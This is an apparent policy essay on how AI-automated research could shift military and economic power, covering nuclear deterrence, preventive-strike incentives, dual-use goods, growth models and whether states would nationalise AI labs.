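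The side that is hiding could use AI too, to design quieter machinery or better decoys. But the side that is searching may be able to act on new ideas faster. A navy can reanalyse old recordings with new software, or add detectors a few at a time, while the other side has to modify submarines that took eight years to build. Changes to nuclear warheads are also slow. Generous and colleagues note that even modest ones typically take a decade. If AI made research ten times faster, scientists could make a century's worth of progress at the old pace in that time.

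They doubt that modifying the present weapons would be enough. They would rather the United States prepared many different means of retaliation, so that no one discovery could defeat them all, although they accept that this might start an arms race. The navy is still buying submarines, and in July 2026 it awarded $76.6 billion for five Columbia-class submarines and nine smaller Virginia-class ones, as Ceder (2026) reported in *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*.

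### What a decisive advantage requires

Finding some of a rival's submarines would be a serious military gain but not a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman write that superintelligence would provide a decisive advantage only if it improved military capability abruptly and overcame nuclear deterrence.

If the improvement came gradually, other states could run their own AI projects and stay roughly level. If they saw they were going to lose, they would have time to interfere. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that slow gains could add up to a decisive advantage if nobody stopped the leader, but they think this unlikely.

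The second condition is very hard to meet because nuclear deterrence works even if most of the weapons fail. The United States might win an all-out war with China and still not think victory worth the loss of one large city. Suppose a nuclear power keeps five missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one before it can fire. If these chances are independent, the attacker still has a 23% chance of missing at least one submarine (1 − 0.95⁵). To bring that down to 1%, it would need a 99.8% chance of destroying each one. It would also have to deal with the land-based missiles at about the same time, without having been able to rehearse the whole attack.

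Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. He suggests that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%". If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have meant three nuclear explosions. Most of his proposals need huge amounts of equipment, so they would have to go through all the slow steps that follow a discovery unless industry had sped up too.

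The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report his view and a second doubt, that spies might soon erase any advantage. But they are not convinced that anyone can settle the matter. They liken people guessing what a superintelligence could do against a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, and it applies equally to confident predictions of victory.

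*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its enemies in most conflicts but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, while a state with a strategic monopoly could do as it liked. The Gulf War is at best an example of subnuclear dominance, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A lead in automated research could plausibly bring subnuclear dominance long before a strategic monopoly, which it might never bring.

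### The incentive to strike first

A rival can act before it knows which kind of advantage the leader will get. Pruet and colleagues consider a nation that is permanently behind in AI and can either wait or attack the leader's AI programme. If AI improves military power gradually, the weaker nation has little reason to attack, because it would lose more in the war than by falling somewhat further behind. If it expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, it may expect to lose less by attacking than by waiting.

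The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. The weaker nation does better by attacking if

s · p · D > W

Here p is the chance that the leader will gain the advantage if left alone, D is how much the weaker nation would then lose, s is the chance that an attack would prevent the leader from gaining the advantage, and W is the weaker nation's expected loss from the war that follows. If D is 100, representing complete domination, p is 90% and the attack has a 50% chance of working, the weaker nation gains by attacking as long as W is less than 45. If AI brings only a moderate advantage, with D at 20, the limit falls to 9.

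These numbers are invented, but the inequality shows which facts matter. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, so p seems small to them. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme, which lowers s. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so W could be enormous. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

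Katzke and Futerman think that a state might also choose a more limited attack, using cyber sabotage or a small conventional strike in the hope of keeping the war small. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such sabotage to deter every country from seeking a strategic monopoly. They note that early in the nuclear age the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It never did so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Governments have evidently found such attacks easier to consider than to carry out, even when they knew much more about the weapon than anyone now knows about superintelligence.

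Secrecy does not solve this problem for the leader. If spies can steal the leader's research, as Katzke and Futerman point out, the rival can keep up and the advantage disappears. If they cannot, the rival has more reason to use force. A rival with poor information may also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could each enter a crisis believing they were ahead.

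Slow production can make a rival less or more likely to attack. Shipyards and missile tests are easier to see than research inside a data centre, and Pruet and colleagues think a nation is less likely to strike if it believes it has time to respond. Twelve years would often be enough to develop a countermeasure. If none seemed possible, the rival would have those twelve years to attack before the new weapons entered service.

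## Whether the line between economic and military power disappears

A discovery that takes twelve years to become a weapon may start earning money much sooner. While a navy tests a submarine detector made from a new superconductor, hospitals could already be buying cheaper scanners made from the same material. People who say that AI "fuses" economic and military power usually have examples like this in mind, but the word covers three separate claims:

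- *Shared inputs:* the same researchers, computing power and laboratories can serve industry or the armed forces.
- *Shared discoveries:* the same result is useful to both.
- *Convertible wealth:* a country that grows rich can quickly turn its wealth into arms.

Any of these can be true without the others. Bakeries and tank factories both run on electricity, but only the factories make weapons. A country whose industry makes nothing of military value can still pay for an army with the profits.

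### Four discoveries

The Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, supports all three claims better than almost any other invention. Farmers use ammonia compounds as fertiliser, and chemists can turn ammonia into nitric acid, which they need to make TNT and most other military explosives. The German company BASF opened the first full-scale ammonia plant in 1913 to make fertiliser. War broke out the next year, and by mid-1915 the plant was supplying large quantities of nitrates for explosives.

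Even so, BASF first had to build equipment to convert the ammonia, and other factories had to make the explosives and fill the shells. Shells and fertiliser also competed for ammonia, and German harvests fell during the war partly because farmers were short of nitrogen. According to Pruet and colleagues, the process also had the slower effect of helping to destabilise existing alliances and power structures, by freeing Germany from its dependence on natural saltpetre.

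The marine chronometer needed no conversion for military use, because merchant ships and navies used the same clock. Navigators found their longitude by comparing local time, which they judged from the sun, with the time at a known place, which the chronometer kept. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock that was wrong by one minute put the calculated position off by a quarter of a degree, or about 28 kilometres at the equator.

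The British state had a naval interest in the chronometer from the start, though Pruet and colleagues present it as a commercial invention. Parliament offered its prize for finding longitude in 1714, seven years after four navy ships ran aground off the Isles of Scilly with heavy loss of life. John Harrison's clock passed its first sea trial in the early 1760s. But good copies were expensive, and the navy did not issue them routinely until the 1820s.

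Miotto and Pascali (2025), in *Solving the longitude puzzle*, studied the chronometer's effects by comparing sea regions where local weather made it more or less useful. They argue that it significantly changed ships' ocean routes, and that this profoundly affected the expansion of the British Empire and where cities grew outside Europe. Trade and conquest followed the same routes, so it would be hard to separate the chronometer's economic effects from its military ones.

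A new cancer drug, by contrast, would not help an army win a battle, though it might save some soldiers and its sales would bring in taxes. But the research and tools used to develop it can overlap with those used for weapons. Modern chemotherapy began in 1942, when doctors at Yale treated a cancer patient with nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas that scientists were studying for the war. Eighty years later, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a drug company's AI model for finding drugs and made it reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them.

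Stealth coatings, by contrast, have few civilian uses. Electronics companies use similar materials to reduce interference, but airlines need their planes to be visible to air traffic control. A stealth coating absorbs radar waves, so a plane sends back a weaker echo. The range at which a radar can detect the plane falls only with the fourth root of the echo's strength. A coating that absorbs 90% of the energy therefore shortens the range by only 44%, and designers must also shape the plane specially to make it very hard to detect. Pruet and colleagues list such coatings among the advances that could unsettle deterrence, because planes and ships that are harder to detect give a defender less warning.

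Ammonia and accurate clocks had both civilian and military uses because they were ingredients or tools that suited many purposes. The drug and the coating are finished products, each designed for one job. AI-automated research would presumably produce many discoveries of both kinds, so a country's total number of discoveries would be a poor measure of how many its armed forces could use.

### Measuring dual use

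Dual use is a matter of degree. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, score goods from 0 to 1 by their importance to the military:

military use = C / σ

C is roughly the share of a product's sales that ends up with the US Department of Defense, including indirect sales, such as a chip in a radio that goes into a tank. σ (sigma) measures how easily buyers can switch to the same product from another country. If C is 60% and σ is 3, the product scores 0.2.

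The highest score, 0.66, goes to a type of aluminium powder, which rocket makers use in solid fuel. Warships score 0.58 and tanks 0.56. Cruise ships score 0.40 because the method starts from whole industries, and American shipyards sell mainly to the navy. Missile makers sell mostly to the military and drug companies mostly to households, while chip and plastics makers sell to both. Most of the goods that governments class as dual use are inputs to other products, such as the machine tools that shape both golf clubs and parts for Russia's Iskander missiles.

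The European Union's list of dual-use goods grew from about 600 product codes to 1,200 in under two decades. By 2023, the listed categories covered 45% of world trade, up from 25% in 2007, although most goods in those categories go to civilians and more than three-quarters of product codes were still not on the list. Alekseev and Lin found that the list grew most sharply after Russia's attacks on Ukraine, and the additions in 2022 included air conditioners and refrigerators. European officials added these because they had become more worried about where the goods were going, not because the goods had become more useful as weapons. The list's growth is therefore weak evidence that technology is erasing the line between civilian and military goods.

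Frontier models would be hard to score in this way, because a bank and an air force can use the same model. Pruet and colleagues point out that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. A company that trains a model for civilian customers therefore also makes it better at many military tasks, whether or not anyone intends this.

The money behind the models is mostly civilian too. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Department of Defense's whole budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion the next year. The research aid that Pruet and colleagues expect governments to gain is being built by a private effort about as large as those governments' own defence research.

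### Moving AI researchers between problems

Human researchers cannot easily change fields. A cancer biologist would need years of training to design a stealth coating, and might refuse. If an AI model knows both fields well enough, its operator can move ten thousand copies from one to the other by giving them new instructions. Automated research therefore greatly strengthens the claim that economic and military power depend on the same inputs.

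Shared inputs and shared discoveries have opposite effects on the choice between civilian and military research. When only the inputs are shared, the two compete, as farms and shell factories did for German ammonia. When discoveries are shared, civilian research helps the armed forces as well. A simple equation combines the two effects:

M = m + s · c

M is the research that benefits the armed forces, m is research done directly for them, c is civilian research, and s is the fraction of civilian research that also has military value. If s is 1, civilian research benefits the armed forces as much as military research does, and if s is 0, it doesn't benefit them at all.

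Suppose two countries each have 100 units of research capacity, and s is 5%. One puts 10 units into military research and 90 into civilian research, so its M is 14.5. The other splits its capacity equally, so its M is 52.5. If AI then makes the first country's civilian research ten times as productive, its M rises to 55, slightly more than its rival's, even though it has added no weapons researchers. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured s for AI research, but they show how a very large civilian research effort could matter to the armed forces even if only a small part of it was useful to them.

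The first country could also match its rival by moving 40 units from civilian to military research. This might take years with human scientists. How long it would take with AI depends on more than the models. Pruet and colleagues propose that governments measure their "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between deciding to use a country's computing power for a national purpose and having that power available.

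A long delay in putting AI chips to military use can cancel a large lead in the number of chips. Suppose one country has five million, about as many as Pruet and colleagues estimate for the United States, but needs a year to convert them. Its rival has one million and needs only a few days. The rival's total military computing will stay ahead for about the first 15 months.

A government's existing computers may not help much. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, found that the American government's supercomputers tended to be specialised for work other than AI and to have security rules that varied between systems. They thought commercial data centres might serve the government better for some kinds of AI. But a commercial data centre would need approval to handle military secrets, so the government might have automated researchers before it could give them secret military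 problems to work on.

### Power and plenty

Similar arguments about wealth and military power date back to at least 1693, when the English pamphleteer James Whiston wrote that gunpowder weapons and the riches of the Indies had made war "rather an expense of money than men". He thought that if England managed its trade well, it could command the trade of the world, and therefore the world itself.

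Whiston was a mercantilist, one of the many European writers and officials of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries who wanted the state to direct trade for the nation's benefit. In *Power versus Plenty as Objectives of Foreign Policy*, the economist Jacob Viner (1948) argued that practically all mercantilists would have accepted four propositions: wealth is essential to power; power helps a country to gain or keep wealth; each is worth having for its own sake; and the two are in harmony in the long run, although a country may have to make economic sacrifices for its security for a time. Viner was disputing the view, common among later historians, that mercantilists valued wealth only as a means to power. Erasmus Forum's *Free Trade Truths* (2023) reprints the four propositions.

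Anyone who thinks AI will make a country both rich and strong could accept all four. But wealth and power can support each other and still be different things, and governments have sometimes had to choose between them. In the 1740s, English companies insured French ships against capture by the British navy while the two countries were at war. Parliament debated the practice at length and refused to ban it. During a later war that was partly about the fur trade, a French ambassador complained that so many people were being killed for a few hats.

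Viner also noticed that many mercantilists mistakenly thought of wealth as relative, like military power, which one country can gain only if another loses it. At least one concluded that plague or famine in a neighbouring country was good for business. Daniels and Chang help explain this mistake. They write that before the Industrial Revolution, productivity grew so slowly that conquering territory was a main way for a group to increase its wealth.

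Two countries can both get richer or both have a cure for cancer, but only one can have the stronger navy. This difference will remain however closely AI ties research to weapons.

In the late 1980s and 1990s, the political scientist Joanne Gowa combined the gains from trade with this relative view of military power. A country that imports cheap cloth needs fewer weavers, so some of them can make guns instead. Trade therefore makes both partners richer and gives both more resources for arms. A partner's additional resources for arms are a further benefit if it is an ally but a danger if it is an adversary, so Gowa expected governments to trade more freely with their allies.

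The evidence on whether alliances increase trade is mixed. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, notes that earlier studies had disagreed. Alekseev and Lin found a clearer pattern for dual-use goods. In 1990, members of the same Cold War bloc traded these goods with each other as if they received a 40% subsidy. The effect had disappeared by 2019, but the war in Ukraine has since brought part of it back.

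Trade can also make rivals less dangerous. *Arming in the Global Economy* (2019) models two countries in conflict over productive resources. Trade between them gives each country less reason to arm, whatever the other's level of arms. It reduces the resources they divert to the conflict overall if their mixes of resources are similar enough, but otherwise it can lead one of them to arm more.

Automated research would speed up Gowa's effect. Suppose an American company sells a rival country an AI system that only designs drugs. The rival can then move some of its chemists from medicine to explosives, although the system has no military use of its own. Retraining the chemists would take time, but if the rival was already using AI to design drugs and the new system needed less computing power, the rival could move the spare computing power to weapons research almost at once.

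### Turning wealth into arms

Factories are much harder to convert. In the Second World War, the American car industry switched to making arms about as fast as anyone could have hoped. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and completed the first bomber there the next year, but the plant did not reach its peak rate of about one an hour until 1944.

A poorer country can do a lot of damage before a richer one outbuilds it. Daniels and Chang cite the strategist Andrew Marshall's reminder that Japan in 1938 had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, yet built a navy that could challenge the American one. The United States eventually built far more ships and aircraft than Japan, but by then the war had been going on for years.

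Even a quick conversion needs factories in the right place. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could affect economic growth, expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States even if American companies have a large lead in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he imagines American AI telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. The United States could earn a great deal from this, but in a war the robot factories would still be in Germany.

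### Growth alone

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson leaves military matters aside. His main question is whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage without using its wealth for arms, simply by growing until every other economy was insignificant.

In the past, a large economy did not necessarily grow faster than a small one. If both grow at 3% a year, their relative size stays the same. Davidson thinks this may change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country can then use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. He uses this equation to illustrate it:

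Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time, and k sets the speed of growth. The economy grows at a rate of k times its current size, so a larger economy grows faster. The table shows two economies that start at 60 and 40, with k at 0.001 and time in years.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
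| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger economy starts growing at 6% a year and the smaller one at 4%. By year 15, the rates are 60% and 10%. Under the equation, the larger economy would become infinite a few months before year 17, so the equation can only describe the period before resources or physical limits slow growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

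Growth on this scale would make an arms race very unequal. If the larger country spends 3% of its output on its armed forces, the smaller one can match it at first by spending 4.5% of its own. By year 15 it would need to spend 18%, and by year 16 about 40%.

Trade is a serious objection. If the two countries trade so freely that they work as a single economy with an output of 100, both start out growing at 10% a year and their shares do not change. After five years, the larger country has an output of 120. Without trade, its output would have been 86, nearly 30% less, and its share only three percentage points higher. This is the old choice between power and wealth, and a leader that wants to dominate has to accept the lost output while its advantage is still small.

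Some governments might accept it. Alekseev and Lin estimated from American military spending that the United States values winning a potential conflict with China at 2.5 times its own annual output, although the figure depends heavily on their assumptions about existing weapons stocks.

Refusing to trade also works only for a country or bloc with more than half the world economy. The United States has about a quarter. If it cut itself off and everyone else kept trading, then by the same equation its share would fall from 25% to 10% in ten years. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

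No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised machines and materials from many countries, and Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. He thinks a leading country might still accept this loss if its economy was about to start doubling every year, or might reduce its trade gradually instead. He is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's inventions, which only a large, well-coordinated effort could prevent.

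His conclusion is tentative, and even an overwhelming economic lead would not let a country dominate others while nuclear deterrence held. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

### What still separates the two

However easily AI researchers can change tasks, computing power spent on one problem is not available for another. A government that moves half of its AI medical researchers to missile design gives up half of its AI medical research. It has to decide how many lost treatments the added security is worth, just as governments have long had to choose between hospitals and warships. More computing power lets it do more of both, but it still has to decide how much to give each.

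Military research also needs things that civilian research does not produce. An AI model trained on all the published chemistry could generate a thousand candidate radar-absorbing coatings. To find out which ones work on a particular bomber, engineers need secret measurements of the aircraft and a range where they can test it against real radars. A government can give a model access to such records, as Los Alamos proposes to do with its own, but a company cannot get them by training a larger model. Codebreaking is an exception, and the recent RSA results needed neither secret records nor a test range.

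A weapon usually has only one lawful buyer in each country, its government. Thousands of hospitals might buy a better scanner, and each sale helps pay for the next model, but nobody will pay to develop a stealth coating unless a defence ministry orders one. Civilian research capacity therefore does not turn into weapons on its own, however large it is. Alekseev and Lin calculate that subsidies and other support for domestic industry affect the military balance about five times as much as trade restrictions do, because countries make most of their weapons at home. If so, much military power still depends on what governments choose to fund.

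Laws also distinguish between uses of the same material. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and it counts a toxic chemical as one unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. Export rules treat a tank differently from a machine tool that could make tank parts. Some governments deliberately weaken such distinctions. China, for example, has a policy of integrating civilian and military technology, which would be unnecessary if the two had already merged.

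Checking what something is used for is a weaker safeguard for AI than for chemicals, because AI can be put to a new use so quickly. An inspector who finds a thousand tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient can ask what the factory needs it for. But if the inspector finds AI systems designing drugs in a data centre, there might be no way to tell what they will be designing a few days later.

The claim about shared inputs is therefore the strongest of the three. It holds wherever AI can do most of a research project on computers, provided the government can obtain the models and computing power and supply any secret data the work requires. It is weaker for projects that need special laboratories or test ranges. Shared discoveries are common among materials, algorithms and manufacturing processes, but much rarer among finished products such as drugs and coatings. Turning wealth into arms still usually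 takes years, and AI will shorten that time only if factories become as easy to redirect as AI researchers.

On this evidence, the third premise is too strong. Outsiders can still tell a cancer drug from a missile, and a country that spends its computing power on drugs will have fewer missile designs. But outsiders may no longer be able to judge how soon that country could switch to designing missiles.

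## Why a state might control research capacity, and why it might not

If a rival could switch its AI from drug research to missile research within days, a government has good reason to keep its own best AI out of that rival's hands. It might treat research capacity like plutonium, as a strategic asset that nobody may use without the government's permission.

### Four degrees of control

A state can also involve itself in research without going that far.

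| Degree | What the state does | What the laboratory still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Finds out who is doing what research, and with how much computing power | Everything |
| Licensing | Grants or refuses permission for particular research, models or sales | What to work on, within the terms of its licence |
| Directing work | Sets problems for the laboratory, or takes first call on its computing power | How to solve them, and what to do with any capacity left over |
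| Ownership | Owns the laboratory and appoints its managers | Whatever the managers allow |

Licensing creates a controlled strategic asset because the laboratory must ask the state for permission, which monitoring alone does not require. State ownership may not create one, since many governments own universities whose scientists choose their own topics and publish the results. A state can also control a company tightly without owning any shares in it.

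In June 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicted that the United States would move through similar stages and take outright ownership of AI labs only as a last resort in a crisis. In its view, ownership matters less than who has the authority to decide when a frontier model is safe to release.

### The argument for control

The forecast that states will control research capacity rests on an argument with four premises of its own:

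1. States control things that could decide wars.
2. Research capacity could decide wars.
3. A state can identify research capacity and keep hold of it.
4. Controlling it would not destroy more than it secures.

States do not always control the resources that matter in war. Oil, steel and wheat have all helped to decide wars, yet in peacetime many governments leave them mostly to private companies. Governments control plutonium much more tightly, partly because it has few civilian buyers. Whether a state would control AI research therefore depends largely on whether that research is more like plutonium or more like steel.

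The second does not require a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, since breaking a rival's codes could be enough to win a smaller war. Hendrycks and colleagues make the stronger claim that superintelligence would be "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". A government that believed this would want to guard a frontier model more closely than any single weapon, because it would expect the model to lead to many new weapons.

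A state can control some parts of research capacity more easily than others. Data centres are large and easy to find. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring a country's AI power by its total computing power and the number of frontier models it has in each generation, much as analysts count fighter aircraft. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which states learned to track. But a thief can copy model weights, which is impossible with uranium, and an employee can take knowledge of a new training method to another company. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Lawfare* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

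### Patents, bombs and occupied Germany

Before the First World War, German companies dominated the market for synthetic dyes. The chemistry of dyes is close to that of explosives and poison gas, so the United States had commercial and military reasons to want the German companies' methods. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let American firms apply for licences to use German-owned patents, and a year later Congress allowed the government to sell the patents. In 1919, a new private corporation, the Chemical Foundation, bought about 4,500 of them for roughly $250,000 and licensed them to American companies.

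The American government thus took the results of German research and spread them among private firms, which is nearly the opposite of a secret programme. This seems to have worked, though slowly. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena estimated in 2012 that American inventors later produced about 20% more patents in the affected areas of chemistry. But the German patents left out much of what the German chemists knew. The American company DuPont hired several of Bayer's chemists at high salaries to help with its dyes. An ammonia plant that the US government built in Alabama during the war, using an American version of the Haber process, never worked properly.

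The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the clearest case of a state controlling research because the research might decide a war. Hendrycks and colleagues put its cost at 0.4% of American GDP. The army owned the sites, decided what the scientists worked on and restricted what they could tell each other. But it left much of the work to contractors. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, and the University of California managed Los Alamos.

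After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on fissile material and made most information about it secret from the moment anyone produced it. In 1954, Congress moved from government ownership of reactors to licensing private owners, largely because it wanted a civilian nuclear power industry. By then the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the project, had tested its own bomb.

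AI companies already sell their technology to businesses, whereas nobody was selling nuclear fission to businesses when the Manhattan Project began in 1942. The government therefore built new research capacity without having to take over or disrupt an existing industry.

Control over research went furthest in occupied Germany, which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed through the Allied Control Council. The Council's Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), banned applied research on wholly or primarily military subjects and provided for control of other fields where research might "create a war potential". *Applied Science Restricted In Germany* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1946) reported that the banned subjects included applied nuclear physics, rocket propulsion and gas turbine engines. Gas turbines can drive power stations as well as jet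 aircraft, but the ban covered research for either use.

The law combined prohibition with monitoring and licensing. The Control Council required everyone doing research or technical work at a research establishment to register with the occupying authorities. Anyone who broke the law faced up to five years in prison or, in serious cases, hard labour for life or execution, and a court could dissolve the institute (Control Council, Article X). Institutes in the American zone applied for permission to operate and sent in reports, which the CIA's *Research Establishments* later catalogued for 1946 to 1948. Even in 1949, when West Germany had its own government, the occupying powers kept authority over scientific research related to disarmament (Federal Register, 1949).

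Law No. 25 shows that states can treat research itself, including research with peaceful uses, as a source of military power. But the occupiers were restricting a defeated enemy, and Germans bore most of the losses. A government that restricted its own companies would bear such losses itself. The occupiers also did not dismiss scientists merely for having developed weapons, and the United States brought in more than 1,500 German specialists to work on rockets and other projects.

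### Research that governments left open

In peacetime, states have often left even very important dual-use research alone. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 and showed it to military officials before announcing it in 1948, and the military did not stop the announcement. In 1952, Bell taught engineers from 40 companies, 14 of them foreign, how to make transistors. Each company paid $25,000 towards future royalties. Soviet engineers had built their own transistor by 1949, with help from American publications. The Pentagon got its advantage by paying for further research and buying large numbers of early devices for its missiles and radios.

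Cryptography came closer to being a controlled asset. In 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to warn a professional society that academics who published or presented work on codes might be breaking arms export rules. The inventors of RSA published their system anyway. The NSA later persuaded some researchers to voluntarily submit papers for review before publication. For about two more decades, the government restricted exports of strong encryption software but left most of the underlying research unrestricted.

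American officials also considered restricting university research more generally, because they feared the Soviet Union was benefiting from it. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Dale Corson found that universities accounted for very little of the damaging leakage, and recommended staying ahead by doing better research. President Reagan's 1985 policy was to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify work that national security required the government to control.

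These cases count against the claim that states control whatever could decide wars, but they are weaker evidence about frontier models. A Soviet engineer who read about the transistor still had to learn how to make one, whereas a rival with enough chips could use a stolen frontier model almost immediately.

### Military value, economic value and both

A state has little reason to share a purely military technology. If a state discovers a new stealth coating, publishing the formula would help its rivals and bring almost no civilian benefit, so it will probably set up a secret programme. With a purely economic technology, such as a cancer drug, secrecy would only keep the treatment from patients. States usually govern such technologies through safety tests, patents and competition law.

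AI research capacity has both kinds of value. If a state keeps it secret, hospitals and manufacturers lose the discoveries it could have made for them. If it lets anyone use it, rivals can design weapons with it. A simple formula shows how this trade-off works for a single discovery. Secrecy is worthwhile if

(m − c) · T − F > 0

Here m is the yearly military value of being the only country with the discovery, c is the yearly civilian benefit that secrecy gives up, and T is the number of years before a rival makes or steals the discovery. F is the fixed cost of secrecy, including secure buildings, security clearances and the delay while staff wait for clearance.

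Suppose, using invented numbers, that m is 30, c is 10 and F is 40. Secrecy then gains the state 20 a year and takes two years to make up for F. If a rival would need five years to catch up, the state ends up 60 ahead. But if the rival also has automated researchers and needs only one year, the state ends up 20 behind. So while faster research can strengthen the case for secrecy, it can also weaken it, because secrets would not last as long.

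People who focus only on AI's military value or only on its economic value tend to reach simpler conclusions, but they leave out about half of what makes the policy difficult. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to take over the companies. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons because people use his chips for video games, medical imaging and logistics. The Cairo Review acknowledges that Huang also has a commercial interest in selling chips.

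### Private firms with priority for the state

The state can avoid some of the trade-off by controlling particular uses instead of all research capacity. A company could sell its models to hospitals and banks while government scientists used the same models for secret work on secure computers. In a crisis, the state could claim priority access to the company's computing power.

The Cairo Review considers this the most likely outcome in the United States. Companies would stay in private hands but operate somewhat like defence contractors, with security clearances, compulsory reporting and secret projects for the government. The state would get much of the military value and avoid difficult legal disputes over compensation and intellectual property. Civilian customers would keep paying for most of the research.

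China may reach a similar arrangement from a different starting point. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize its AI companies because it can already steer them through procurement, computing power, standards and administrative instructions. It also describes worry among Chinese officials that too much control would drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who make the companies useful.

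Unlike a defence contractor that makes fighter aircraft and depends on one main customer, a frontier AI company earns most of its money elsewhere and can afford to refuse a government's demands. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful uses.

Priority access also does little to keep the capacity from rivals. If foreign customers can use a model for chemistry, some of them can use it for explosives, so the state may want a say in who buys it. But restrictions on foreign buyers reduce the civilian income that made private ownership attractive. According to the Cairo Review, they are also likely to push some foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese models with downloadable weights, which Washington cannot switch off.

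I expect this compromise to last only while governments think they have time. If a rival appeared to be making a sudden military breakthrough, a government might decide that priority access was inadequate because the company could still refuse.

### Whether state direction slows research

Adam Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He rejects both because they assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

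Thierer argues mainly that markets are a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so it helps to have many companies trying different ones and losing money when they are wrong. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which methods to develop. He thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows that such control damages competition, innovation and free speech. To address the risks of AI, he prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

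Thierer's argument is more persuasive when nobody knows which discovery will matter. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since state direction produced a bomb in about three years, but the army knew what it wanted and could afford to pursue several ways of making bomb material at once. A state could probably direct AI researchers towards building a particular submarine detector without much loss, but it would probably do badly if it had to plan all AI research in advance.

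A government might also accept slower progress if less of it leaked to rivals. Suppose a private industry improves its AI by 100% a year, but rivals obtain 80% of each advance through theft, purchases or departing staff. Under state control, progress falls to 60% a year and leakage to 20%. The country's yearly gain over its rivals would rise from 20% to 48% of its starting level, but the AI available to its economy would be much less capable. Thierer would presumably doubt that state control could reduce leakage so much, and Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project gives that doubt some support.

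Soft control can distort research too. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay jhallard wrote after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, points out that officials can easily see benchmark scores and compliance paperwork but not how quickly a laboratory turns new ideas into better models. Companies that depend on government favour might therefore put more effort into what officials can see.

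### Who would pay

Customers and investors now pay for most frontier AI research. *Soft Nationalization* puts private funding of the industry at more than $1 trillion and calls comparisons with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive". The Manhattan Project's 0.4% share of American GDP would be about $120 billion a year today, and a government spending at that rate would need more than eight years to reach $1 trillion.

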